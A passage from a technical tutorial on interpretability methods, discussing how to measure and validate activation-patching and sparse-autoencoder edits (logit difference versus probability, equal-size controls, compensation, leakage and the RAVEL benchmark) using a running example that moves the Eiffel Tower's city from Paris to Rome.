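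They recommend log-odds, for which they prove a convenient rule: adding c to one logit, with the others fixed, adds exactly c to that token's log-odds. The proof is short. A token's odds are P / (1 − P), and S cancels again, which leaves

odds of Rome = exp(Rome logit) / sum of exp(logit) over all other tokens

Adding c to the Rome logit multiplies the numerator of the odds by exp(c) and leaves the denominator unchanged, so the log-odds rise by c. Going from a probability of 99% to 99.9999% raises the odds from 99 to 999,999, which increases the log-odds by 9.22.

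The log-odds of Rome compare it with everything else the model might say, while the logit difference compares it with Paris alone. Wang and colleagues were studying how Llama-2 avoids a correct answer when the prompt forbids it, so they had one answer to track and no particular replacement. The Rome edit has a specific replacement, so the logit difference fits it better.

### Zhang and Nanda's comparison

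The choice of metric can change a scientific conclusion. Zhang and Nanda tested this on the claim that GPT-2 XL processes facts mainly at the subject's last token. They extended their comparison of noise with swapped subjects to every token position, restoring five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time. They summed the effects over all layers at the subject's last token and divided the total by the corresponding sum for the subject's middle tokens.

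| How they altered the prompt | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding noise to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When subjects are swapped, the last token matters more than four times as much as the middle ones if the effect is measured by probability, but only slightly more if it is measured by logit difference. When noise is used instead, the last token matters less than the middle ones by logit difference. Probability also gave the last token a larger share than logit difference did when other numbers of layers were restored together.

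The shape of the probability curve may explain much of this, because its steep part magnifies an effect that brings an answer close to the top, while its flatter parts shrink other effects. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, and nobody knows the true ratio. But it does show that an experimenter who picks "Tower" over "Eiffel" from a sweep should check whether a different metric leads to the same choice.

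Their second case uses the sentences about John and Mary, which GPT-2 small completes with the help of name-copying heads. Earlier research had found two other heads that make the right name, "Mary", less likely. Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" in the prompt to "Mary", then restored the heads' original outputs one at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average.

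After the swap, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. The threshold for detection was a fall of 0.027. One harmful head lowered the probability by 0.022, so it was detected with logit difference and KL divergence but not with probability. Replacing all the names with unrelated ones, a stronger change, left the right name with a probability of 0.0005. Both harmful heads could then be detected with logit difference but not with probability.

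The same thing would happen in a search for latents that oppose the Rome edit. In the base run, P(Rome) is 0.018. A latent that pushes the Rome logit down from 2 to 0 lowers this probability by only 1.5 percentage points, but it raises the logit difference from 4 to 6. Leaving out such a latent could mean using a much stronger edit than necessary.

Zhang and Nanda recommend generally avoiding probability and using logit difference, with KL divergence as a reasonable alternative. They tested the metrics in searches for important components, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. They didn't test which metric best describes a finished edit.

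### The case for probabilities

Any measure that compares only Paris and Rome misses changes in other cities' logits. Those changes can also affect the model's output, because the model picks words by probability. Suppose the edit had also raised London's logit from 1 to 9. The logit difference between Paris and Rome would still be −1, and the normalised effect would still be 0.625. But Rome's probability would be 0.007 and London's 0.991, so the model would output London as the Eiffel Tower's location.

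Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) defend probabilities on similar grounds in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, a study of how three families of models answer multiple-choice questions. They argue that probabilities are better than logits for three purposes: getting some idea of where an answer ranks in the whole vocabulary, comparing models whose logits have different scales, and distinguishing a change specific to the answers from one that affects every token. They also accept Zhang and Nanda's argument about components that demote an answer, so they report both metrics.

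The two positions concern different stages of the work, so they conflict less than they seem to. While choosing latents, an experimenter needs to see partial effects, including those that don't yet change the answer, so a metric that is close to linear helps a great deal. Once the edit is complete, the experimenter needs to know whether the model says "Rome", which a probability or a flip rate measures directly. Heimersheim and Nanda make much the same distinction when they recommend continuous metrics for exploring and accept accuracy for confirming.

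### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly keep the logit difference and add a second measure to capture what it misses. Some checked this choice on their own data. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts words for living things with words for objects. It compared three measures: the average logit difference between the two sets, a version restricted to the highest-scoring words, and the difference in average probability. The full average logit difference was stable across models, whereas the probability measure gave results in a narrow range. This supports Zhang and Nanda's preference for the logit difference, though it comes from one paper on one task and doesn't repeat their experiments.

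This squeezing can be common. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgments, the models gave "acceptable" a probability below 0.1 in 59% of the examples. In those examples, shifts in probability were negligible, but shifts in logits were still meaningful. The same applies to an edit that starts from a P(Rome) of 0.018.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) adds the difference between the two answers' probabilities for tasks where raw logits might mislead, for example because neighbouring tokens take up a disproportionate share of the probability. This measure lies between −1 and 1, which makes it easier to compare across prompts. Like the probabilities themselves, it changes little with the logit difference near either end of its range. In the running example, raising the logit difference from 4 to 6 raises the measure only from 0.955 to 0.986.

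Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, use perhaps the most useful combination of measures for an edit like this one. Their models follow rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". They report the normalised logit difference and a flip rate that compares only the two answers. A flip counts only if the two answers together have at least 0.30 of the probability. The edited Rome example meets this condition, with 0.256 + 0.696 = 0.952, but the London version fails, with 0.009. The condition keeps patches that wreck the output from counting as successes, although the exact threshold is a matter of judgment.

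Logit difference is still the better guide to which latents affect the answer, but few of the newer papers rely on it alone to describe the result.

### Reporting the results

The first thing to report is the pair of answers, which the experimenter should fix before running the edit. Choosing the pair afterwards makes it possible to pick whichever competitor the edit happened to beat. If an answer has several forms, such as "Rome" and "Roma", one can add their probabilities before taking the logarithm. *Rule vs.Consequence* does this with four forms of each judgment:

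log [sum of probabilities of the original answer's forms] − log [sum of probabilities of the new answer's forms]

With one form on each side this is the ordinary logit difference.

Other papers compare an answer with an average over its competitors. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, for example, uses the logit of the original confidence level minus the mean logit of the nine others. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) scores the change in the right answer's logit relative to the mean change over all four options, so a component can score higher by lowering the wrong options as well as by raising the right one. These measures are sensible when there is no single alternative, but they would hide the result of the Rome edit. Paris minus the mean of the other three tokens falls from 5 to 1.33, which is still positive even though Rome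 now has the highest logit. Papers call several of these quantities "logit difference", so a reader needs the formula as well as the name.

An average over prompts can hide failures in the same way. If ten paraphrases all end at −1, the edit works on all ten. If five end at −6 and five at 4, the average is also −1, but the edit fails on half of them. Makelov and colleagues report both kinds of figure for patches to GPT-2 small on the sentences about John and Mary:

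| Patch | Average fractional decrease | Prompts on which the answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in a feed-forward layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| A direction found from gradients | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| The whole residual-stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

They prefer the fractional decrease because several components often perform the same function, and three patches like the first would together change the answer reliably. This reasoning is fair when looking for components. (They also argue that the model doesn't normally use this direction, which can't be determined from either number.) But they describe an average above 100% as a sign that the patch succeeds more often than not, and the second row doesn't support this. It is safer to report the flip rate and a plot of the individual prompts next to any average.

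A small denominator can also inflate a normalised score. For example, the base, edited and source runs might have logit differences of 4, −1 and −4 on one prompt, for a score of 0.625. On a second prompt they might be 0.2, −0.8 and −0.2, for a score of 1.0 / 0.4 = 2.5. The average score is 1.56, mostly because of the second prompt, on which the model barely had a preference before the edit. Judged by that average, the edit appears to go well beyond the source prompt.

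One remedy is to leave such prompts out. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) removes pairs with small denominators, which left 229 of 256 in one task. Researchers should choose the cut-off before seeing the results and report how many prompts they removed. Another remedy is to average the numerators and denominators separately, then divide, as *A Implies B* (2024) does in a study of logical reasoning. For the two prompts above, this gives (5 + 1) / (8 + 0.4) = 0.71. This method keeps every prompt, but it gives more weight to those where the base and source runs are far apart.

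Uncertainty comes mainly from the choice of prompts, since a model run twice on the same text normally gives the same logits. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patches 160 pairs of prompts and calls an effect significant if its 95% interval excludes zero. It reports both the logit difference and the two answers' log-probabilities. A sweep over 36 layers, three kinds of component and two directions of patching produces 216 intervals for each metric. About 11 of these would exclude zero by chance even if no patch had any effect, so a single significant layer is weak evidence.

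The interval also has to match the claim. Twenty paraphrases about the Eiffel Tower can show how much the wording matters, but they test only one fact. To support a claim about facts in general, the experimenter needs to test many facts and should treat the prompts about each one as a group. A paired test is better than two separate intervals for comparing the flip rates of two edits on the same prompts. Thavarasa and Sukumar use McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts where the two results differ.

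The formulas above use natural logarithms, so one unit of log-odds matches one logit, but *Forbidden Facts* gives some of its results in base 10. Forbidding the right answer lowered its base-10 log-odds by an average of 3.055, which is about 7 logits, or a factor of more than 1,000 in the odds.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding another metric takes almost no extra compute compared with running the model. They suggest a table with one row for each experiment and one column for each metric, and they trust the logit difference most when the metrics give conflicting results. For the Rome edit, reasonable columns are the logit difference before and after, the normalised effect, both answers' probabilities, their combined probability, and whether "Rome" is the top token. Conflicting results are often informative. If the logit difference has gone from 4 to −1 but Rome's probability is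 still 0.01, most of the probability is on other tokens, and the experimenter should look at the list of top tokens before claiming that the edit worked.

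## Checking that the answer was replaced and not merely damaged

Suppose an edit sets all four logits in the running example to 1. This edit doesn't favour Rome, and it even lowers Rome's logit, but it looks half successful by several of the usual measures. The table compares it with the two-latent edit that turned "France" off and "Italy" on. The numbers are invented, as before.

| | Before | Two-latent edit | Flattening edit |
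|---|---|---|---|
| Paris logit | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Rome logit | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| London logit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| other logit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Logit difference (Paris − Rome) | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Normalised effect | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| P(Rome) | 0.018 | 0.696 | 0.25 |
| Rome's lead over London | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The flattening edit moves the logit difference from 4 to 0, half the distance to the Colosseum prompt's −4, and makes Rome about 14 times as probable. But the last row shows that it damaged the original answer without replacing it with Rome. An edit that inserts Rome should raise Rome relative to cities unrelated to the edit. The two-latent edit increases Rome's lead over London from 1 to 3, while the flattening edit reduces that lead to 0.

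Exact flattening is unlikely, but near-flattening can easily happen because the model divides the final vector by its size before computing the logits. If an edit adds a vector ten times as long as the original, at right angles to it and to the unembedding vectors of all four tokens, the logits shrink to about 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The logit difference is then 0.4 and the normalised effect is 0.45, though the added vector contains no information about any city. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to most others, so an oversized edit in almost any direction could have this effect.

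Flattening alone can't put Rome ahead, since it only shrinks Paris's lead. But once that lead is close to zero, small accidental effects determine the order, and Rome might overtake Paris on about half of a large set of prompts. A 50% flip rate measured on only these two answers is therefore weaker evidence of replacement than it seems.

### The checks and the errors they catch

| Check | Error it can catch |
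|---|---|
| Both answers' logits, reported separately | Paris fell but Rome didn't rise |
| A third answer of the same kind, such as London | The edit flattened the logits or raised every city |
| Random latents or directions, with edits of equal size | Any change of that size would have done the same |
| The unedited reconstruction | The autoencoder's error caused the change |
| A sweep of strengths | The effect appears only far outside the normal range of activations |
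| Held-out prompts | The latents or the strength fit only a few prompts |
| Generated text | "Rome" comes first, but the model can't continue sensibly |

The separate logits have to be compared with a reference, such as the average logit of a dozen other cities, preferably including some Italian ones. If Milan and Venice rise as much as Rome, the edit has inserted Italy rather than Rome specifically, and Rome is ahead only because it was already the most likely Italian city. Averaging over several cities also helps because, if London were the only reference, an edit that happened to lower London's logit would increase Rome's lead without promoting Rome.

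The sweep of strengths should include negative values. For small edits, reversing the sign should push the model towards Paris by about as much as attribution predicts, but a large irrelevant vector shrinks the logits whichever way it points. A sentence or two of generated text is enough to notice if the model has begun repeating one word, as Arad and colleagues' model did with "school".

### Controls of equal size

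The most informative control is usually another edit of the same size. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, ran this control on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first used each model's weights to flag latents whose decoder directions promote a coherent group of tokens. A latent was flagged if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and in their embeddings, and if its scores were concentrated on few tokens. One flagged latent promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled".

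They then drew 100 flagged latents from each of eight layers in each model. For each latent, they ran the model on the prompt that activates it most, cut off at the token where its activation peaks, and set the latent to zero. As a control, they zeroed a second latent from the same layer that was active at the same position, had a decoder direction within 5% of the first one's length, and failed all three tests of coherence. In both cases they measured the change in the logit of the flagged latent's top token.

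Removing the flagged latent moved this logit by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, and removing its neighbour moved it by 0.02 to 0.12. The flagged latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of the pairs. Liu and Deng couldn't find a match for every latent, so some layers had far fewer than 100 pairs. Layer 30 of Llama had only 51.

The gap is too large and too consistent to be an accident, but the two edits were probably not equal in size. Zeroing a latent subtracts its value times its decoder direction. Liu and Deng matched the lengths of the directions, not the values, and they chose each prompt because the flagged latent peaked there. If the flagged latent has a value of 50 and its neighbour 5, the first edit is ten times as large. The ratio between the two medians ranges from about 11 to 230, so unequal edits could explain much of the gap at some layers, but probably not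 at every layer. Liu and Deng also report the absolute size of the change, which doesn't show whether the logit moved in the expected direction.

For the Rome edit, the experimenter can match the whole edit instead. The steps are:

1. Compute the vector that the edit adds to the activation, and its length.
2. Pick random latents that are active in the base or source run, as many as the edit uses.
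3. Change them in a random mixture, scaled so that the added vector has the same length.
4. Apply it at the same layer and position, and record Rome's lead over London along with the logit difference.
5. Repeat this 99 times.

If none of the 99 control edits increases Rome's lead as much as the real edit does, the real edit ranks first out of 100, which an arbitrary edit would do about 1% of the time. Active latents are a stricter control than random directions because the model is more likely to respond to directions that real prompts activate.

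### An audit of multiple-choice answers

*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of single latents against random ones. The study used Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its main measure is the margin, the logit of the correct letter minus the logit of the strongest wrong letter. The wrong letter has the same role as Rome, but it can differ from question to question.

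They looked for latents that predict wrong answers, then dropped those that mostly track the format. To identify the latents to drop, they wrote each question in three layouts and four answer orders, and measured how much each latent's activity depended on layout, order, the letter of the correct answer, or the text's topic and length. They kept 55 latents that passed this filter and whose decoder directions were strongly aligned with the difference between the two letters' logits.

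Each edit changed one latent, by setting it to zero, setting it to its mean, or raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. The edits covered every token of the question, every token of the answer options, or the final token. The controls were random latents active on the same test questions. The final-token experiments also included HalluSAE, an earlier method for finding latents linked to false answers, adapted here to these models.

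| Latents | Position | Edits | Average absolute change in margin | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | Question | 21,110 | 0.158 | 16 | 17 |
| Random | Question | 15,150 | 0.135 | 1 | 9 |
| Selected | Options | 20,170 | 0.216 | 19 | 19 |
| Random | Options | 13,395 | 0.159 | 7 | 4 |
| Selected | Final token | 2,500 | 0.154 | 2 | 9 |
| Random | Final token | 9,950 | 0.237 | 18 | 22 |
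| HalluSAE | Final token | 3,650 | 1.760 | 5 | 9 |

On the question and the options together, editing the selected latents moved the margin by 0.187, against 0.146 for random active latents, and corrected 0.189% of the wrong answers, against 0.058%. Since random latents produced most of the same shift, without this control the 0.187 could be mistaken for the effect of finding the right latents. At the final token, the random latents had the larger effect. After Nourbakhsh and colleagues adjusted for the size of the edits and other differences, the selected latents still had a clear advantage only on the options.

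In over 41,000 edits to the question and options, the selected latents corrected 35 answers and spoiled 36. The near-even split is partly due to the design, because the tests included some latents that favour the right answer and others that favour a wrong one, and both removed and strengthened them. But the selected latents' effects were no more consistent in direction across layouts and answer orders than those of random latents. Testing the Rome edit with a single wording could therefore easily give a result that reverses under another wording.

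HalluSAE shows that latents can move the margin a lot without correcting more answers. Its latents moved the margin about seven times as far as random latents did, but corrected nearly the same share of wrong answers (0.332%, against 0.347% for the random latents). Most of HalluSAE's latents failed the format filter, and the typical one was active on 58% of inputs, compared with about 0.1% for the other two groups.

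Varying the strength of the edit only weakly separated selected latents from random ones. Raising a selected latent by four standard deviations instead of one increased the average change on the question and options from 0.164 to 0.268. But the change grew at every step for only 51.8% of latent-prompt pairs, compared with 46.6% for random latents. A steady rise with strength is therefore weak evidence unless the control edits don't show the same rise.

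Nourbakhsh and colleagues define separate changes for the correct answer's logit and the wrong answer's logit, which would reveal a flattening edit. But their tables give only the margin, the correct answer's probability and the flips, so readers can't tell how much of the change came from promoting one answer and how much from suppressing the other. They also chose their latents to predict errors in general, and latents chosen by attribution for one fact may well do better.

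### A patch that works through an unused pathway

An edit can pass all these checks and still mislead the experimenter about how the model normally produces its answer. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network so small that one can follow every number. It takes an input x, computes three hidden values and returns an output:

hidden values = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

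The first hidden value has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output, but it is zero for every input. Only the third carries x to the output.

Suppose we now run the network on 1 and patch in the value from a run on 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first and second hidden values. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) in the base run and (5, 0, 5) in the source run, so the runs differ along this direction only because their first values differ. The patch spreads that difference over both values, adding 2 to each, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5. The patch took its information from the first value, which doesn't affect the output, and changed the output through the second value, which is 0 for every input. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant.

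They argue that feed-forward layers have many dimensions where this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each of these layers computes 3,072 neuron values and compresses them into the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on the layer's output. Using the sentences about John and Mary, they trained a direction in one feed-forward layer to change which name the model prefers, and compared it with a direction trained in the residual stream.

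| What they patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The figures are average fractional decreases in the logit difference. The residual stream has no strictly disconnected part, so the researchers used the part that the name-copying heads ignore. In the feed-forward layer, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the original answer. The researchers even found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

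They also tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, with prompts like "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Patching along one trained direction in a feed-forward layer could change the model's answer from Paris to Rome. The effect vanished when they removed the direction's disconnected part, and patching the entire layer did almost nothing. They suggest this explains Hase and colleagues' finding that ROME can insert a fact at layers where causal tracing doesn't locate it. In layers 20 to 35, a ROME edit is close to an intervention along a single direction, and that intervention also depends on the direction's disconnected part.

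### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that real activations vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation can also have a disconnected part, and removing that part would weaken its patch too. In the small network, they remove the disconnected part of the third hidden value, which everyone agrees carries the input, and calculate that the patch from 5 into 1 then gives only 1.8.

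That example is less damaging than it looks, because their calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than one unit, and the formula for patching along a direction requires a length of exactly one. Once the direction is rescaled, the output is the full 5, so the genuine direction passes. The misleading direction then passes too, because the network has a single output and only one direction can affect it. The small network is therefore a good illustration of how the effect arises but a poor place to test for it. Even without this example, a disconnected part doesn't prove that a direction is spurious.

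Wu and colleagues' criticisms of the experiments are stronger. The direction in the feed-forward layer changed the answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which they count as a failure to find anything. They also object to measuring success by the fractional decrease in logit difference. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the model behaves as before. In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only return the source prompt's answer. Wu and colleagues want directions trained on many examples and tested on others.

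This last objection applies directly to a mask trained on the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum alone. The latents it selects should also work for pairs that played no part in choosing them, such as Big Ben and the Brandenburg Gate, with London and Berlin as the answers. (These pairs will need different city latents, so what carries over is the method of selection, or a mask trained on many cities.)

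The two sides agree on more than the titles suggest. Wu and colleagues repeated the John and Mary experiment and also found a direction that changed the answer on about 70% of prompts in the residual stream but hardly worked in the feed-forward layer. Geiger is also a co-author of the conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper, which describes the effect as strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. Both sides support testing on held-out examples, and Makelov and colleagues recommend working in the residual stream, through which everything that earlier layers contribute at a position must pass.

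An SAE on the residual stream should be less exposed to the problem, since its decoder directions are trained to fit how real activations vary, not to produce the answer. But a latent's encoder and decoder use different directions, so the encoder could detect something that has no effect on later layers while the decoder adds something that does. A simple test is to copy the whole activation from the Colosseum prompt at the same layer and position. If changing a few latents produces "Rome" and copying the whole activation does not, the edit is probably doing something that the model doesn't normally do. That matters a great deal for the claim that these latents are where the model represents the tower's city, though it may not matter to someone who only wants the model to say "Rome".

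### Later layers that compensate

A real effect can also look too small. When an experimenter removes one component, later components that normally do little may take over some of its work, which researchers call self-repair. A 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues found this behaviour in large language models, and Makelov and colleagues, citing that study, note that it can make patching miss components that matter. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup heads can do much the same job as the main name-copying heads on the John and Mary sentences.

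Suppose turning off the France latent directly lowers the Paris logit by 3, but a later attention head adds 2 back, perhaps using information from the word "Eiffel". The measured drop is then only 1, so the experimenter might discard the latent as unimportant. Normalisation can also offset part of the drop. If removing a latent makes the final vector 10% shorter, dividing by its length makes everything that remains about 11% larger.

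The experimenter can detect compensation by running the edit twice, once normally and once with the outputs of all later attention and feed-forward layers held at their values from the base run. In this example, the Paris logit falls by 3 with those outputs held fixed but by only 1 in the normal run, so compensation offsets 2 of the 3-point drop. The frozen run is only a diagnostic, because the edit has to work when later layers respond to it.

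Compensation is another reason to test latents in groups, and to add evidence for Rome as well as remove evidence for Paris. It also complicates the random controls, because editing a random latent unrelated to the answer may trigger no compensation, while editing an important one does. Comparing the two effects can therefore understate how much the important latent normally contributes.

### Answers that change for another reason

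Some latents affect factual answers without representing any particular fact. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to find latents that indicate whether a model recognises a name, such as an athlete's or a film's. Changing these latents could make a chat model refuse to answer questions about entities it knew, or invent details about entities it didn't. Their evidence suggests that the latents interfere with later attention heads that carry facts about the entity to the final position.

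Turning on an "unrecognised" latent at "Tower" could therefore lower the Paris logit substantially without changing the model's representation of the city. The logits of the other cities should reveal this, because the edit does not favour Rome. Copying latents from the Colosseum prompt mostly avoids the problem, since neither landmark should activate the "unrecognised" latent. A source prompt about an obscure church in Rome might be less safe, because the church could activate that latent and the edit would copy it along with the city.

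*Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2025) presents SpARE, a method for steering a model toward either its prompt or what it learned in training when the two conflict. SpARE identifies SAE latents that influence which source the model uses and edits them while the model runs.

An edit that only makes the model rely more on the prompt could pass for a successful Rome edit if the test prompt mentions Rome. Take the prompt "A guidebook places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". A model that answers "Paris" is relying on memory, and the edit will switch its answer to "Rome". Comparing Rome's logit with those of other cities wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the edit does favour Rome on this prompt. Replacing Rome with London in the prompt would reveal it, because the edited model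 should then answer "London". On the original prompt, which names no city, it should still answer "Paris".

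## Leakage into other facts about the same subject

An edit that passes all these checks changes the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's city to Rome, but it may also change the answer for the tower's material to stone. Other facts about the edited subject are the hardest to leave unchanged. The activation at "Tower" can't depend on later words, so an edit there adds the same vector in "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Eiffel Tower is made of", and can't be limited to prompts about the city. A prompt about the Louvre activates different latents, which the experimenter can use to distinguish it from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower.

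The edit avoids leakage only if the added vector doesn't affect how later layers compute the answers to other questions about the subject. Suppose the answer about the tower's material depends on the activation x only through the dot product m · x. Adding v to x changes this product by m · v, which is zero only if v is orthogonal to m. To avoid all leakage, v must also be orthogonal to the corresponding vectors for the tower's designer, its height and every other fact the model has learned about it, but v can only be a combination of the decoder directions of the edited latents.

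Some facts may be impossible to edit separately. France is in Europe, so a model could derive the continent from the country in its later layers, without representing the continent separately at "Tower". Any edit to the country at that position would then also affect the model's answer about the continent.

### A leakage score

Leakage is easiest to compare between edits as a fraction of the intended change:

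leakage = mean absolute change on control questions / change on the target question

Both changes are measured in logit differences. Each control question needs its own pair of answers, and the change on the target is positive if it favours the new answer. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Question about the tower | Pair | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City (target) | Paris − Rome | 4 | −1 | −5 |
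| Material | iron − stone | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Designer | Gustave − Leonardo | 6 | 6.5 | +0.5 |
| Century | nineteenth − first | 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The control questions moved by 1, 0.5 and 1.5, an average of 1, and the target moved by 5, so the leakage is 1/5, or 0.2. The average uses absolute values because the designer's +0.5 would otherwise cancel part of the other two changes.

The model now dates the tower to the first century, even though the leakage is only 0.2. The score doesn't reflect this error because it averages over the questions and ignores how close each answer was to changing. It can also stay the same while an edit gets more harmful. If all the effects are proportional to the edit's strength, doubling the strength doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the leakage is still 0.2 even though the wrong century now leads the correct one by 2 logits.

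Very weak edits cause the opposite problem. An edit that moves the target by 0.1 and the controls by 0.1 has a leakage of 1, even though it barely changes either. Like any logit difference, the score also doesn't measure a change to a third answer such as "glass". It makes sense to report the score together with the share of control answers that changed, and to compare only edits that move the target by about the same amount.

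### RAVEL

The standard test for this kind of leakage, *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), counts changed answers instead of measuring logits. It covers five kinds of subject, each with at least four attributes. The largest group is 3,552 cities, with their country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. To test the continent, for example, the experimenter takes the part of the activation that is supposed to represent the continent in "Tokyo is a large city" and copies it into prompts about Paris. The model should then put Paris in Asia but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

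The score is the average of two accuracies:

cause = share of questions about the target attribute that get the source city's answer

isolation = share of questions about other attributes that keep the base city's answer

score = (cause + isolation) / 2

Huang and colleagues also used the benchmark to test distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method that looks for directions in the activation instead of choosing among existing latents. It uses a matrix W whose rows are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and edits the activation by

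x′ = x + WᵀW (source activation − x)

The product WᵀW keeps only the part of the difference that lies along those vectors. Everything outside the chosen directions stays unchanged, so DAS has no reconstruction error. Training starts from random vectors, makes the edit, compares the model's answer with the wanted one, and adjusts W by gradient descent. Plain DAS trains only to change the target answer (cause), while a multi-task version also trains on questions whose answers should stay the same.

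These results are for Llama2-7B on cities not used to train the methods. The neuron mask selects individual coordinates of the residual stream, which researchers in this area call neurons.

| Method | Cause | Isolation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 23.7 | 81.9 | 52.8 |
| Neuron mask, multi-task | 59.9 | 63.8 | 61.8 |
| DAS | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 |
| DAS, multi-task | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73.4 |

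The SAE's score of 52.8 is at most about 5 points better than making no edit. Llama2-7B answers 97.1% of these city questions correctly without any edit, so doing nothing would have an isolation of about 97 and a score of at least 48. For language, the SAE edit had an isolation of 91.8 but a cause of only 5.0, so it leaked little because it had little effect. This was a limited test of SAEs, though, because the autoencoder had only 16,384 latents and Huang and colleagues chose among them with a linear classifier, which favours latents that detect an attribute over those that control it.

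All five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude, but language and continent were separable. Isolation also improved with depth for the country directions found by multi-task DAS, rising from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. An experimenter who can make the Rome edit at several layers could therefore try the later ones first, as long as the model still uses the activation at "Tower" there.

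### Countries and continents in GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger tested SAEs more fairly by using only two attributes, country and continent, and choosing the latents with a trained mask. GPT-2 small is a weak model, so they put five solved examples before each question. With these examples, the model got both attributes right for 40 of the one-token cities. The 40 × 40 pairs of these cities give 1,600 interventions for each attribute. They used 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

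They compared four public SAEs with a mask over neurons and with DAS. Two of the SAEs, from Apollo Research, were also trained to keep the language model's output the same (labelled "e2e", for end-to-end). One of these two was trained to keep the later layers' activations the same as well ("e2e+ds"). The table gives the results at layer 1 for edits that should change the country and keep the continent. The last column is the share of country questions that GPT-2 small still answered correctly when they replaced its activation with the SAE's unedited reconstruction.

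| Method | Country changed | Continent kept | Score | Knowledge left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96% | 46% | 71 | 100% |
| DAS | 94% | 93% | 94 | 100% |
| OpenAI SAE | 95% | 51% | 73 | 95% |
| Bloom SAE | 49% | 36% | 43 | 56% |
| Apollo SAE (e2e) | 84% | 24% | 54 | 67% |
| Apollo SAE (e2e+ds) | 86% | 33% | 59 | 1% |

A score of 73 may sound like partial success, but two edits that separate nothing are a better standard than zero. Suppose a fraction p of the pairs have both cities on the same continent, and a fraction q have both in the same country. Copying the whole activation should always change the country, and it keeps the right continent only when the two cities share one. Doing nothing always keeps the continent, and it gives the right country only when the cities share that too. If the model answers perfectly, the scores are:

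copying everything = (100 + 100p) / 2 = 50 + 50p

doing nothing = (100q + 100) / 2 = 50 + 50q

Chaudhary and Geiger don't report p, but we can roughly estimate it from their neuron mask. The mask copied 89% of the neurons, which is close to copying everything, and kept the continent 46% of the time. If p is about 0.46, copying everything scores 73. A hypothetical set of 25 North American, 9 European and 6 Asian cities would have about this p, since (25² + 9² + 6²) / 40² = 0.464. Doing nothing scores at least 51, because a city paired with itself counts as a success, and at most 73, because cities in the same country are normally on the same continent.

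So the best SAE scored about as well as overwriting the entire activation. In the other direction, where the edit should change the continent and keep the country, the SAE also scored 73, with 49% of continents changed and 97% of countries kept. Doing nothing in this direction would also score about 73 (50 + 50p). The SAE's two-point lead over neurons for country edits is also too small to mean much on a test set of this size.

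The continent accuracies are more informative if we exclude pairs that share a continent, since leakage can't produce a wrong answer on those. If the OpenAI SAE got all of those pairs right, it kept the continent on only about (51 − 46) / 54, or 9%, of the remaining pairs. The same calculation gives 87% for DAS. Both figures depend on the estimate that 46% of pairs share a continent, but a modest error in it wouldn't close the gap. The Rome edit has the same problem, because the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both in Europe. A control question about the tower's material would be a better test of leakage than one about its continent, since the two landmarks are made of different materials.

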